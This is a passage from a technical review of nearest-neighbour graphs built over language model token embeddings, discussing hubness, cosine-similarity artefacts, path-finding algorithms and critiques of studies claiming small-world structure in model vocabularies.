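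Nielsen and colleagues consider these hubs harmless. In every combination, a model's top prediction was right 5 to 11 percentage points more often when it was a hub, though this may be because common words are easier to predict. The link between hubs and word frequency is partly learned. Pythia's predictions already had hubs after 512 training steps, but on Bookcorpus the correlation with frequency rose from 0.39 at that point to 0.72 at the end of training.

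Researchers also compare vectors in ways that the model never does, and there the hubs are a nuisance. Comparing the unembedding vectors with one another gave these results:

| Model | Hubs (Euclidean) | Highest k-occurrence (Euclidean) | Hubs (cosine) | Highest k-occurrence (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 219 | 7,010 | 213 | 480 |
| OLMo | 182 | 16,758 | 2 | 153 |
| OPT | 121 | 49,567 | 131 | 17,868 |
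| Mistral | 92 | 15,492 | 42 | 5,908 |
| Llama | 154 | 75,630 | 157 | 9,633 |

The biggest hubs are mostly junk, including line breaks followed by long runs of spaces in Pythia, a placeholder called "madeupword0000" in OPT, and fragments such as "remn" and "glimp" in OLMo. With Euclidean distance, the correlation between k-occurrence and frequency ranged from −0.45 to 0.05, and most of Pythia's hubs never occur in Pile10k. Cosine similarity nearly eliminated the hubs in OLMo but not in the other models. In OPT it raised the skewness from 134 to 188 even though the highest k-occurrence fell by almost two thirds, so skewness alone can be misleading. Converting each model's own dot products into probabilities still left 11 to 115 hubs per model.

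Activations also had hubs. When Nielsen and colleagues compared the last-layer activations of whole passages by Euclidean distance, they found 26 to 404 hubs, and the highest k-occurrence ranged from 200 to 2,723. In Pythia, a passage citing research on packing boxes was among the ten nearest neighbours of a passage about an eviction.

### Short vectors, narrow cones and frequency

Distance concentration does not explain all of these hubs, because junk hubs also appeared in OLMo, Mistral and Llama, where the distances between unembedding vectors ranged down to zero. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) describes another mechanism. In a space with many dimensions, two ordinary vectors of length 1 are nearly at right angles and so about 1.41 apart. A vector of almost no length is only about 1 away from each of them, which makes it the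 nearest neighbour of both. In the input embeddings of Qwen3.8-27B, the shortest tenth of the vectors contains the nearest neighbour of 99.7% of the other tokens. The nuisance hubs in the table may have the same cause, but Quemy did not examine unembedding vectors.

These short vectors can distort other measurements too. Quemy used distances to near neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the input embeddings effectively use. For GLM-4.7, removing the shortest tenth of the vectors lowered the estimate from 71 to 18, while removing a random tenth raised it to 77. In most models, normalising the vectors had a similar effect to removing the shortest ones. But GLM-4.7 has 485 vectors with almost no length that all point the same way, so normalising moves them to almost the same point, and they then fill the neighbour lists of nearby tokens.

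Vector length also depends on word frequency, but the direction of the effect varies by model. Frequent tokens tend to have longer vectors in the six Pythia models and Kimi K3, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.51, and shorter ones in GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with correlations of −0.46 and −0.29. A graph based on Euclidean distance may therefore favour rare tokens in one model and common ones in another. Frequency also affects the angles between vectors because, under Wang's theorem, a rare token's position need not reflect how the token is used. Comparisons are safer between words of similar frequency.

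Cosine similarity distinguishes vectors less clearly when they all lie in a narrow cone. In *Geometry of Semantic Space*, Bounias and Ploux (2026) studied CamemBERT, a French language model, using text from a public consultation in France. They averaged activations to make a vector for each group of words that regularly occur together, such as "dance, opera, theatre". The cosine similarities between these groups centred on about 0.9. Bounias and Ploux attribute this to the high number of dimensions. But in Lopez Fune's simulations, random vectors with a positive mean had high cosine similarities in any number of dimensions, and standardising them brought their average similarity to 0. The cone therefore more likely comes from a component that all the vectors share.

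A cone creates hubs because a vector on its axis is more similar to the other vectors than they usually are to each other. If the average similarity between two vectors is 0.90 and they share only the common component, each has a similarity of about 0.95 to a vector on the axis, because 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.90.

### Do many meanings meet at a well-connected word?

A word with many links may be merely a hub rather than a word that connects many meanings. A hub's neighbours should have little to do with it, and it should lose most of its links when the researcher centres the vectors or keeps only mutual links. If the word does connect many meanings, its neighbours should fall into several coherent groups, and paths from one topic to another should run through it.

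Most of the evidence favours the second reading. The biggest hubs in Nielsen and colleagues' table have no meanings to bring together. Degrees were about as uneven in Hu's random graphs as in the real ones. Bounias and Ploux built two graphs over the same groups of words, one from CamemBERT's vectors and one from counts of which words occur together. In the CamemBERT graph, a few groups had up to 100 links and many had fewer than four, but none had a high betweenness, which is the share of shortest paths that run through a group. In the co-occurrence graph, no group had more than 25 links, but some clearly connected topics. For example, the group "oil, rapeseed, soy" joined ecology to agriculture and had a betweenness of 0.08. In this one model and one collection of texts, the groups with the most links were not the ones that connected topics.

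A token can also have a high degree because the vocabulary contains many near-duplicates of it, as it does for the brackets and semicolons with the most links in Hu's graphs. Links between near-duplicates are accurate but uninteresting. A word can also be both ambiguous and a hub. If the vector for "bank" lies between words about finance and words about rivers, it is probably nearer the mean than the vectors of words with one meaning. A direct test would compare degree with the number of dictionary senses among equally frequent words, before and after centring the vectors.

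Whatever its cause, a hub creates shortcuts. In a graph of Llama's unembedding vectors built with Euclidean distance, k = 10 and the one-sided rule, the biggest hub is on the neighbour lists of 75,630 of the 128,256 tokens, or 59%. Any two of these tokens are at most two links apart, and they make up 35% of all pairs in the vocabulary. With cosine similarity, the biggest hub connects only about 0.6% of pairs this way, but there are 156 other hubs.

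Weighting links by distance only partly solves this. A two-link path through a junk token whose vector is near the origin has a length of about 2, while a chain of five closely related words, each 0.6 from the next, has a length of 2.4. The shortest path therefore runs through the junk token.

### Neighbours that change

Concentration also makes neighbour lists unstable. When the two best candidates are almost equally similar to a token, a small change in the vectors can swap them. Lopez Fune added slight noise to simulated vectors and found that the nearest neighbour changed more often as the number of dimensions increased. Those vectors were random, with no real relationships between them, so neighbours in a trained model should be more stable.

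With older word-vector programs, a new training run can change many of a word's nearest neighbours. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) measured how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours two sets of vectors share. For "international", the average over three sets was four out of ten. *Word Embeddings* (2020) attributes such differences mainly to the random starting vectors and the order of the documents, and warns that fixing both would only create a false sense of reliability. In *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024), word2vec's neighbours varied most within the first 20, the ones most graphs use.

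Language models also start training from random numbers. Retraining a large one is expensive, but copies saved at different stages of one training run provide cheaper evidence. Using cosine similarity, Nielsen and colleagues found no hubs among Pythia's unembedding vectors at step 16,000, 8 at step 64,000 and 213 when training ended at step 143,000. The most connected tokens could therefore differ greatly between graphs from different stages of training.

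Neighbours can also differ between layers. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) measures the share of a word's k nearest neighbours in one space that are also among its k nearest in another, for each layer and for values of k from 5 to 200. This measure suits any comparison of neighbours between two spaces, including two layers. The share expected by chance is k/(n − 1) for n words, so with 200 neighbours and about 5,000 words, two unrelated spaces would overlap by about 4%.

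Changing k can break up communities, but it rarely reveals hubs. Feldbauer and Flexer (2018), in *A comprehensive empirical comparison of hubness reduction in high-dimensional spaces*, found that k-occurrences at values of k from 5 to 30 correlate very strongly with each other, and less strongly with those at k = 1. A hub at k = 10 is therefore probably still a hub at k = 20, and a path that remains after the change may remain because it runs through the hub.

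### Remedies and their costs

Centring takes the least computation of the remedies, since it needs only one pass over the vectors. It changes cosine similarities but not Euclidean distances. Feldbauer and Flexer compared twelve remedies on 50 data sets, measuring the skewness and how well a point's neighbours predicted its category. Centring was not significantly better than plain cosine similarity on either measure, perhaps because subtracting one overall mean does not remove hubs at the centres of clusters. Few of the data sets resemble language model vectors, which often have a larger shared component, so centring may help more with those vectors.

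Keeping only mutual links, where each token is on the other's neighbour list, limits how many links a hub can have. OPT's biggest hub is on 49,567 neighbour lists, but with k = 10 it can keep at most ten links. This rule takes very little computation, but it breaks the graph into more pieces and leaves any token that is on no other token's list without links.

Local scaling adjusts each distance to how crowded the surroundings of its two points are. In the version that Feldbauer and Flexer call NICDM, the new distance is

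d′(x, y) = d(x, y) / √(μ_x μ_y),

where μ_x is the average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours. A hub is close to many points, so its μ is small and its scaled distances grow. Suppose a token with μ = 1.1 lies 1.1 from a hub with μ = 0.8, and 1.2 from a related word with μ = 1.1. The scaled distances are 1.17 and 1.09, so the related word is now the nearer of the two. But scaled distances no longer show how close two tokens really are, and an isolated token can gain links to words that are far away.

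A closely related form of local scaling was the only remedy in the comparison that predicted categories significantly better than both plain Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. Methods that count shared neighbours reduced skewness strongly but made the predictions worse, so a graph with fewer hubs does not necessarily have better links. For 10,000 points, local scaling took 4 seconds on one processor core once the distances had been computed. Its running time grows with the square of the number of points, so 128,256 tokens would take about 11 minutes. Mutual proximity, another effective remedy, took 1,382 seconds in its exact form. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of points, so the same vocabulary would take about a month, though an approximate version is nearly as fast as local scaling.

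Hubs can also interfere with the search for neighbours. *NN-Descent on High-Dimensional Data* (Bratić, Houle and colleagues, 2018) links them to errors in nearest-neighbour descent, the method Khatir and colleagues used to build their graphs. If the search misses a neighbour, later rescaling cannot restore it.

### Checks on a finished graph

A study should report the highest k-occurrence and the share of points that appear in no other point's neighbour list, and it should name the biggest hubs. *GICDM* (2026) gives figures from image models for comparison. Without hubs, fewer than 1% of points would be missing from all lists of five neighbours, but in the paper's least affected data set, 10% were missing.

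Next, the researcher can rebuild the graph with several values of k, and with another seed or model, to see which links and paths remain. Agreement between models rules out accidents of a single training run, but not artefacts that all the models share, such as those due to word frequency. The biggest prediction hubs were nearly the same in all five of Nielsen and colleagues' models.

Comparing a graph with rewired versions of itself shows how much of a result follows from the degrees alone. Each rewiring step replaces two randomly chosen links, a–b and c–d, with a–d and c–b, unless a new link already exists or would join a point to itself. Many such steps scramble the graph but leave each point's degree unchanged. In the one-sided six-word graph with k = 2, replacing quail–duck and soup–bowl with quail–bowl and soup–duck lowers the average clustering coefficient from 0.78 to 0 and shortens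 the route from quail to bowl from three links to one. If paths in a real graph are neither longer nor shorter than those in its rewired versions, their length is not evidence of how the model arranges concepts.

High clustering is less informative in this comparison. Two points that are close to a third are usually fairly close to each other, so nearly any neighbour graph has more triangles than its rewired versions. Rewiring also keeps every hub, so testing whether the degrees are themselves artefacts requires a baseline built from the vectors. Radovanović and colleagues shuffled each dimension's values among the points, which preserves those values but destroys the relations between dimensions. Most of their data sets with many dimensions had considerably more skewed k-occurrences after shuffling, so hubs did not depend on those relations. Shuffling also mixes values from short and long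 vectors, so hardly any short vectors remain and the baseline loses the hubs they cause. Normalising the vectors before shuffling makes the comparison fairer.

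## How a path between two concepts is traced

After building a graph, a researcher picks two points and runs a search algorithm to find a path between them. Many paths usually connect the two points, and algorithms differ in which one they treat as best, so one graph can give different chains between the same two concepts. The six-word example, with one-sided links at k = 2, has few enough routes from quail to bowl to compare them all.

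### Fewest links

Breadth-first search finds a path with the fewest links. It starts at quail and marks the words one link away, duck and chicken. It then marks broth, their only unmarked neighbour, and then soup and bowl, the unmarked neighbours of broth. Each time it marks a word, it records the word it came from. Following these records back from bowl to quail gives the path quail, chicken, broth, bowl.

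No other path in the example has only three links. Larger graphs often have many equally short paths, especially through hubs, and a standard program returns the first one it finds, which depends on the order in which it stores the tokens. A published path may therefore be one of hundreds that are just as short, and a study should report how many there were.

### Smallest total weight

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the path with the smallest sum of link weights. It keeps a provisional total for every word it has reached. At each step it takes the word with the lowest provisional total, makes that total final, and checks whether going through this word lowers the totals of its neighbours.

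If each link has the weight 1 − cos(u, v), the provisional totals from quail are 0.015 for duck and 0.181 for chicken. The algorithm makes duck's total final and lowers chicken's to 0.109 by going through duck. It then reaches broth at 0.218 and soup at 0.228. Bowl's total would be 0.430 directly from broth but is 0.362 through soup, so the resulting path contains all six words. The three-link path would have a total of 0.50.

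The search selects the longer chain because 1 − cos breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For a small angle θ in radians, 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2. Splitting a step in half therefore gives each half about a quarter of the original weight, which halves the total. Splitting it into m equal parts divides the total by about m. A search with this weight inserts intermediate words wherever it can, so a long chain of small steps may result more from the choice of weight than from the model.

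If links are weighted by angle, every route from quail to bowl that never turns back totals 100 degrees, so these routes tie. If links are weighted by straight-line distance, routes with fewer links are slightly shorter, because a direct link between two words is shorter than two links through a word between them.

### The strongest weakest link

A path with a small total can still include one very poor link, so *Narrative Trails* (German, Keith and North, 2025) looks for the path whose weakest link is as strong as possible. The paper connects documents, but the method works for tokens too. In its version of Dijkstra's algorithm, a word's score is the similarity of the weakest link on the best route to it so far, and the search always continues from the word with the highest score. Chicken scores 0.82 directly from quail but 0.91 through duck, and bowl scores 0.79 directly from broth but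 0.87 through soup. This method therefore also returns all six words.

| Measure | quail, chicken, broth, bowl | All six words | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of links | 3 | 5 | four words |
| Sum of 1 − cosine | 0.50 | 0.36 | six words |
| Sum of angles | 100° | 100° | tie |
| Sum of straight-line distances | 1.72 | 1.73 | four words |
| Similarity of the weakest link | 0.79 | 0.87 | six words |

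For every pair of points, the minimum spanning tree contains a path whose weakest link is as strong as possible, so computing the tree once gives all these paths. They can be long, because a tree has no shortcuts. German and colleagues shorten them by checking each run of three documents A, B, C. They drop B if A and C are linked and that link is at most 0.2 weaker than the geometric mean of the two links it replaces. Applied to cosine similarities in the six-word chain, this rule removes "duck" and "soup", which leaves the path with the fewest links. German and colleagues also noticed that the shortened paths in their data came to resemble ordinary shortest paths.

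They tested the method on 10,607 routes that people had taken in a game in which players click from one Wikipedia page to another. They scored each link by its coherence, which combines the angle between two pages' vectors with the similarity of their topics. The weakest link's coherence averaged 0.709 in the method's paths, 0.558 in shortest paths, 0.419 in the players' routes and 0.320 in random sequences of pages. The method's paths scored highest, as expected, because the algorithm maximises this value. The players' lower score suggests that people do not choose routes this way. On one measure, the method's paths resembled the players' routes more than shortest paths did (0.788 against 0.742), but on another, shortest paths were closer.

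A chain of strong links can lack a theme. Shahaf and Guestrin (2011), in *Connecting the Dots Between News Articles*, looked for a chain of articles from the Clinton–Lewinsky affair to the Florida recount of 2000. The shortest path ran through the Microsoft antitrust trial, a Palestinian plan to sell bonds on European markets, and a Palestinian vote that Clinton watched. Each link makes sense by itself; the first two articles, for example, are both about court proceedings. A better chain went through Clinton's impeachment, his acquittal, and Al Gore's election campaign.

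Shahaf and Guestrin first considered scoring a chain of articles by the smallest number of words that any two consecutive articles share. They rejected this score partly because it lets topics appear, vanish and return. Their final score counts a word only over one continuous stretch of the chain, so a chain scores highest when a few important words run through most of it. The graph searches described here have no such condition because they evaluate each link separately.

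### Searching for a word in between

Schmidt (2018), in *Meaning chains with word embeddings*, traced paths by repeatedly looking for a word between two others. The vectors came from word2vec, trained on Google News. A word x counts as lying between a and b if it is closer to both than they are to each other:

cos(x, a) > cos(a, b) and cos(x, b) > cos(a, b).

Among the words that qualify, the program picks the one nearest the midpoint, which has the largest sum cos(x, a) + cos(x, b). For "duck" and "soup" this was "chicken", a bird that often appears in the same contexts as soup. The program then repeated the search in each half. It found "quail" between "duck" and "chicken", and "turkey" between "quail" and "chicken". No word lay between "quail" and "turkey" or between "turkey" and "chicken", so the chain from "quail" to "chicken" was finished.

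In the six-word example, the method first puts broth between quail and bowl, then chicken between quail and broth, then duck between quail and chicken, and finally soup between broth and bowl. It stops dividing a link when no word lies between its two ends, which is the condition for a link in Cuba Gyllensten and Sahlgren's relative neighbourhood graph. Schmidt's program therefore finds a path through that graph without building it.

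The first word the method picks matters most, because every later search takes place on one side of it. Often many words qualify. If a and b are at a right angle, any word with a positive similarity to both counts as lying between them. About a quarter of random vectors meet this condition, which would be some 32,000 tokens in a vocabulary of 128,256. The resulting path can be very indirect. Read from the garden end, the chain from "iPhone" to "garden" goes through a rockery, a pergola, a dining room, a china cabinet, a bookcase, a hardback book, e-readers and the iPad.

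Schmidt suspects that cosine similarity causes these detours and suggests that a distance obeying the triangle inequality might work better. The angle between two vectors is such a distance, but it ranks pairs in the same order as cosine similarity, so the same words would count as lying between a and b, and only the choice among them could change. Adding a condition on the whole chain seems more promising. *A Survey on Event-based News Narrative Extraction* (2023) describes a similar method by Zhu and Oates, which inserts a news article into the middle of each link but also requires every article to be relevant to both ends of the chain.

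### Reading tokens off a straight line

Another method needs no graph. The researcher moves in small steps along the line from one vector to the other and writes down the nearest token at each step. For vectors of length 1, the natural line is an arc of a great circle, the shortest route over the surface of a sphere. *Information Terra* (2026), which uses such arcs to lay out news articles on a globe, gives the formula

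γ(t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) a + sin(tΩ) b] / sin Ω,

where Ω is the angle between a and b, and t runs from 0 at a to 1 at b. A straight line through the space passes through the same directions at a less even pace. With cosine similarity, both therefore give the same tokens if the steps are small enough.

In the example, steps of 20 degrees from quail to bowl give all six words. Steps of 25 degrees miss duck, because chicken is nearer than it at 25 degrees.

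The method works much less well in many dimensions. Schmidt noticed that two words are almost always closer to their own midpoint than any other word is. A third word x is closer only if

cos(x, a) + cos(x, b) > 1 + cos(a, b).

If a and b are at a right angle, x needs an average similarity of 0.5 to both, which is high for a model where unrelated tokens have similarities near 0. The usual output is therefore the first word several times, followed by the second word several times. Excluding the two words from the search does not help much, because a spelling variant with a similarity of 0.8 to a and 0 to b still ranks above a word with a similarity of 0.35 to both, even though the word similar to both is a much better candidate for a concept in between.

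The line is more useful for measuring progress between the two concepts. *Information Terra* finds the point on the arc closest to each document and uses that point's t to measure how far the document has progressed from one end to the other. The paper traced paths between 1,000 random pairs of news articles, choosing each path to make its weakest link as strong as possible, and 814 of the paths moved backwards at least once. Forbidding backward steps weakened the weakest link by only 0.5% on average, and in 646 cases not at all. Quite different paths can therefore have almost the same score, so a tiny difference may decide which words or documents appear on the chosen path.

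### Why paths with few links avoid crowded regions

When the length of a path is its number of links, the shortest path tends to run through regions with few related words. Alamgir and von Luxburg (2012), in *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs*, proved this for graphs that use the one-sided rule.

The reason lies in how far a link reaches. Suppose n points are drawn at random in d dimensions with density p. A small ball of radius r contains about n p η r^d of them, where η is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The distance from a point to its kth nearest neighbour is the radius at which this number equals k:

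r = (k / (n η p))^(1/d).

Links in a crowded region are therefore short, and crossing a stretch of length s takes about s/r of them, which is proportional to s × p^(1/d). The theorem states that, as n grows, the number of links on the shortest path, multiplied by (k/(ηn))^(1/d), approaches the smallest value of

∫ p(x)^(1/d) ds

over all curves between the two points. Each stretch of a curve costs its length times p^(1/d), so a path with few links will take a detour to avoid a crowded region.

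If one region is 1,000 times as dense as another, a path through it uses 31.6 times as many links per unit of length in two dimensions, 2.0 times as many in ten and 1.15 times as many in fifty. In a simulation with 2,000 points in a plane, Alamgir and von Luxburg tried to reconstruct the layout of the points from the number of links between them. The reconstruction stretched the two dense squares in the data and squeezed the sparse area around them.

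They do not expect a drastic effect if the density is nearly uniform or if the data effectively use many dimensions. In fifty dimensions, for example, neighbours are only 13% closer where the density is 1,000 times as high. But having many dimensions may not rule out a drastic effect in language models. If neighbours in one region are twice as close as in another, the density there is 2⁵⁰ times as high, and a path of the same length needs twice as many links, just as it would in two dimensions. The effect depends on how much the distance to the kth neighbour varies across the vocabulary, which a researcher can measure directly.

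A vocabulary may not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes that the points are independent random draws from a density that changes gradually and never drops to 0. It also requires n and k to grow without limit, with k growing somewhat faster than log n but more slowly than n. A vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, with tight groups of spelling variants and probably large empty gaps between clusters. Many token graphs also use a k of 10 or less, which is below the natural logarithm of n (11.8) for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

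Alamgir and von Luxburg also give a guarantee for a finite number of points, but it is informative only if k is greater than 4^d. At d = 9, k would have to exceed 262,144, which is more than the number of tokens in any of Hu's six models, and the lower of Quemy's two estimates for GLM-4.7 was 18 dimensions. The guarantee is therefore uninformative for such a graph. The simpler argument about the reach of links still roughly applies wherever a path crosses regions with different neighbour distances.

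### What distance weights repair

The usual remedy is to weight each link by its straight-line length. A crowded region still takes more links to cross, but the links are shorter, so the two effects cancel. Under conditions similar to the theorem's, the total length of the shortest path approaches the geodesic distance, whatever the density. A threshold graph has little of this bias even when paths are compared only by their number of links, because the maximum link length is the same everywhere.

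The weight 1 − cos overcorrects, drawing paths towards crowded regions. Hwang, Damelin and Hero (2012), in *Shortest Path through Random Points*, studied graphs that link every pair of points and weight each link by its distance raised to a power a greater than 1. They proved that the total weight of a stretch of path is proportional to its length times p^((1−a)/d), where p is the local density of points and d is the dimension. For vectors of length 1, 1 − cos is half the squared distance, so a = 2 and the weight per unit of length is proportional to p^(−1/d). In a crowded region, this weight falls by the same factor by which the number of links per unit of length rises. Alamgir and von Luxburg believe that the result extends to k-nearest-neighbour graphs, because paths would rarely use the long links that these graphs leave out, but they had no proof.

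A researcher who wants to know whether a path runs through well-populated regions should therefore not use either of these measures to find the path, because each one determines the answer in advance.

Weighting links by distance cannot make up for missing links. *Approximating geodesics via random points* (2017) gives the example of a fine square grid in which each point is linked to its four nearest neighbours. However fine the grid, the shortest path along the links from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is a staircase of length 2, while the straight-line distance is about 1.41. Although tokens do not lie on a grid, paths between them probably zigzag too, because ten links per token offer very few directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

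Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, face the same problem but weight links by how strongly the model's output responds to changes along them. They recommend a neighbour graph only if a few thousand samples can cover the space, as in a two-dimensional test problem. For images and embeddings, they recommend adjusting a continuous curve instead.

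### Comparing a path with random pairs

All these searches return a chain between any two connected points, whether or not the concepts are related. German and colleagues present this as an advantage, because with enough data their method can find smooth transitions between unrelated documents. A smooth path is therefore not enough by itself to show that two concepts are related.

A short path between two concepts does not necessarily mean that they are closely related. *MOLIERE* (2017) describes a network of 24.6 million medical terms and abstracts, in which each abstract is linked to the ten other abstracts with the most similar vectors. Most shortest paths in it contain only three to six points. An earlier version also included about 130 general categories, such as "Disease or Syndrome", and many shortest paths ran through them. Two diseases could be two links apart merely because both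 were diseases, so the developers removed the categories.

Sayeedi (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Play Six Degrees of Separation?*, draws a much stronger conclusion from short paths, which is that language models compress distant concepts into a "small world" of at most six steps. Sayeedi took passages of 150 to 300 tokens and used a separate embedding model to pick the two least similar words in each. Sayeedi then linked tokens whose activations had a cosine similarity above a cutoff and used breadth-first search to count the links between the two words. In one example, five links join "Mosquito" to "Jailbreak", with "Virus" among the words in between. At a cutoff of 0.81, the average was 4.93 links in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3.60 in Phi-3-Mini.

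The numbers do not support this. In a random graph with 300 points and an average of three links per point, the shortest path between two points is typically about log 300 / log 3, or 5.2 links. The averages also leave out unconnected pairs and depend on the cutoff. In Phi-3-Mini, lowering the cutoff from 0.85 to 0.75 reduced the average from 4.93 to 2.16 links. The paper also gives two incompatible results for the same layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B at a cutoff of 0.81, with 7.5% of pairs connected in one table and 92.4% in another. Above all, Sayeedi reports no paths between randomly chosen words from the same passages, so readers cannot tell whether the least similar words are unusually close or far apart in the graph.

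To make that comparison, a researcher chooses a score in advance, such as the number of links or the similarity of the weakest link. The researcher then runs the same algorithm on, say, 1,000 random pairs of concepts from the same graph and reports the share that score at least as well as the pair of interest. Pairs with no path between them count as scoring worse.

*Information Terra* gives figures for such a comparison. Its main example is a path from an article on Barack Obama's 2016 comments about Cuba to one on Mexican aid ships in 2021. The path's weakest link has a coherence of 0.698, compared with a median of 0.59 for 1,000 random pairs from the same 540 articles. This is higher than about 82% of the random pairs, but well below the 0.78 needed to reach the top 5%. All the articles come from one collection about Cuba and the United States, so even random pairs have much in common,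 which makes the comparison strict.

Sybrandt, Shtutman and Safro (2018), in *Large-Scale Validation of Hypothesis Generation Systems via Candidate Ranking*, compared 4,319 pairs of medical terms whose relation first appeared in the literature after a cutoff year with as many random pairs that had no recorded relation. The system had access only to earlier papers. For each pair, it built a small neighbour graph of the two terms and related topics, increasing the number of neighbours until a path connected the terms. Every pair therefore had a path, but given one related and one random pair, the related pair had the shorter path 74.0% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

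However, the straight-line distance between the two terms identified the real pair 78.3% of the time without using a graph, and cosine similarity did so 70.9% of the time. A weighted combination of six measures, two of them taken from the graph, reached 83.4%, but Sybrandt and colleagues chose the weights to maximise that figure, so it is probably too high. Path length can therefore reflect a real relation and still add little to a direct comparison of the two vectors. A researcher can test whether it adds anything by comparing the pair of interest with random pairs that have the same direct similarity, and preferably similar word frequencies and numbers of links.

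Selection can also bias the comparison. Someone who traces a hundred paths and publishes the most striking one should compare it with the most striking of a hundred random paths. Path length cannot test a claim about the words along the path, such as "chicken" between "duck" and "soup". Readers could instead rate a mixture of paths from chosen and random pairs without knowing which are which. People easily find a story in a list of words, so their ratings of the random paths would show how much of the apparent meaning comes from the reader.

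## What graphs over a model's vocabulary have shown

Graphs over whole vocabularies contain groups that people recognise at once, such as first names, years and American cities. There is much less evidence that path length in these graphs means anything. Simple counts of which words occur together can account for part of the graphs' structure.

### Names, places and numbers

Khatir and colleagues divided their graphs of input embeddings with Louvain, an algorithm that searches for communities with many links inside them and few between them. Louvain repeatedly moves each token to the neighbouring community that most increases the modularity. Modularity is the share of link weight inside communities, minus the share expected if the links were random but each token kept its total link weight. In the one-sided six-word graph, splitting the words into {quail, duck, chicken} and {broth, soup,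 bowl} keeps six of the seven links inside a community. The expected share is half, so the modularity is 6/7 − 1/2 ≈ 0.36. Louvain also finds communities in random graphs, so its output needs to be checked against other evidence.

For this check, Khatir and colleagues used databases of personal names and of countries, states and cities. In Llama-3, one community held 393 tokens, mostly British and American female names, and 76% of them matched the database. The match rate was 81% for a community of 291 male names, 72% for 340 surnames and 75% for 485 mostly American places. They give no figures for random groups of tokens. The name database lists 983,000 surnames, which presumably include many ordinary words, so random groups might score well above zero. For the older model ALBERT, they counted a community as one of names only if at least 70% of its tokens were popular names somewhere, which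 partly guarantees a high score. The groups are probably real, since random groups of several hundred tokens would be unlikely to consist mostly of female names, but the percentages are not a good measure of their quality.

The check is weaker for abstract categories, because these were chosen to describe the clusters and so will usually fit them fairly well. One ALBERT community held 903 words about society, with subgroups for religion, the military, business, politics, aristocracy and elections. GPT-4 proposed these category names from the words, and then GPT-4 and a human annotator sorted the words into the categories. Between 64% and 84% of the words in each subgroup fitted its category.

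Khatir and colleagues also tested whether consecutive numbers are close together. They counted a number x as ordered if it was among the k nearest neighbours of both x − 1 and x + 1. For the years from 1816 to 2021, 96% were ordered at k = 3 and 98% at k = 5. They also report 86% for k = 1, which is impossible under this definition. The nearest neighbour of 1901 cannot be both 1900 and 1902, so those two years cannot both be ordered. The same applies to any two years that are two apart, so at most about half of all years can be ordered.

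Recognisable categories make up only part of a vocabulary. In Hu's six graphs, 34–45% of the clusters outside the largest one consist entirely of tokens that differ only in capitalisation or surrounding spaces. Even with these variants merged, the largest cluster is much smaller than in random graphs treated the same way, where it holds 22–63% of the points. Hu does not establish what the remaining clusters have in common.

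### Agreement between models

To compare two models, Khatir and colleagues measured how far their lists of k nearest neighbours overlap for the tokens that both models have:

| Models | Shared tokens | k = 3 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B and Llama3-1B | 128,256 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Llama3-70B and Llama2-70B | 22,430 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Llama3-70B and T5-11B | 20,603 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Llama3-3B and T5-3B | 20,603 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
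| ALBERT-XXL and Llama3-3B | 18,640 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The value expected by chance is less than 0.003 in every case, so these models share many neighbours even though they differ in design and training text. Some of the overlap at small k probably comes from spelling variants. In T5, 80% of the tokens with capitalisation variants were in the same community as those variants even at k = 6.

Llama3-70B shares fewer neighbours with a smaller Llama 3 model than with T5-11B, a model of a different design. This is probably because the first comparison covers the whole vocabulary, including rare tokens and fragments, while the tokens that Llama 3 shares with T5 are mostly common ones. Khatir and colleagues also found that T5-11B shares more neighbours with larger T5 models (0.79 at k = 3 for T5-3B) than with smaller ones (0.61 for T5-small), and they infer that larger models form better concepts.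 But they compared each T5 model only with the largest, so the figures could equally mean that models of similar size resemble each other.

Agreement between two models' graphs is weaker evidence when one model started as a copy of the other. Hu compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, the model it was trained from, and found that a token's input embeddings in the two models had an average cosine similarity of 0.988. Their graphs are similar because later training barely changed the vectors.

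### Path lengths in two sizes of Llama 2

Liu and colleagues built graphs from the input embeddings of Llama 2 7B and 70B, which share a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They linked the 1,024,000 most similar pairs of tokens in each model, or 0.2% of all pairs. The clustering coefficient of the whole graph was 0.325 for the 7B model and 0.215 for the 70B model, compared with 0.0032 for a random graph with the same number of links. No two tokens were more than six links apart in either model. They conclude that both graphs are "small worlds", which combine high clustering with short paths, and they relate the six-link maximum to the idea that any two people are six acquaintances apart.

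Neither property says much about language. Nearly any neighbour graph has high clustering, and short paths follow from the number of links. With 64 links per token, a random graph leads from one token to 64 others in one step, about 64² = 4,096 in two, and more than the whole vocabulary in three. The typical path length is therefore about

ln 32,000 / ln 64 = 2.5 links.

On a closer count, about 12% of pairs are within two links of each other and nearly all the rest are three links apart. Paths in the real graphs can be somewhat longer, because many links lead back into the same neighbourhood, but every pair is still between one and six links apart. A difference of one link can therefore be large for that range, and it may depend on a single hub or on the chosen cutoff.

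Some differences in path length do follow meaning. Liu and colleagues compared nine groups of ten words, including months, colours, cities and furniture, with a group of random words. Paths were shorter within groups than between them. Colours had the shortest paths and furniture the longest, which they attributed to ambiguous words such as "chair", which can also mean a person. A simpler explanation may be that the furniture group includes words that aren't furniture, such as "computer", "house" and "room", while the colours include two spellings of the same word, "grey" and "gray".

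They also traced paths between words that are related in WordNet, a database of word meanings. The relations included 464 pairs of a word and its hypernym (a more general term) and 388 pairs of words with a common root. In both models, variants such as "red" and "Red" were directly linked. The 70B model had longer paths for most other relations, as it did for most of the word groups. Liu and colleagues take the longer paths as a sign that the larger model has a richer structure with more nuanced relations. In their example, the 70B model's path from "set" to "collection" moves gradually from singular to plural forms.

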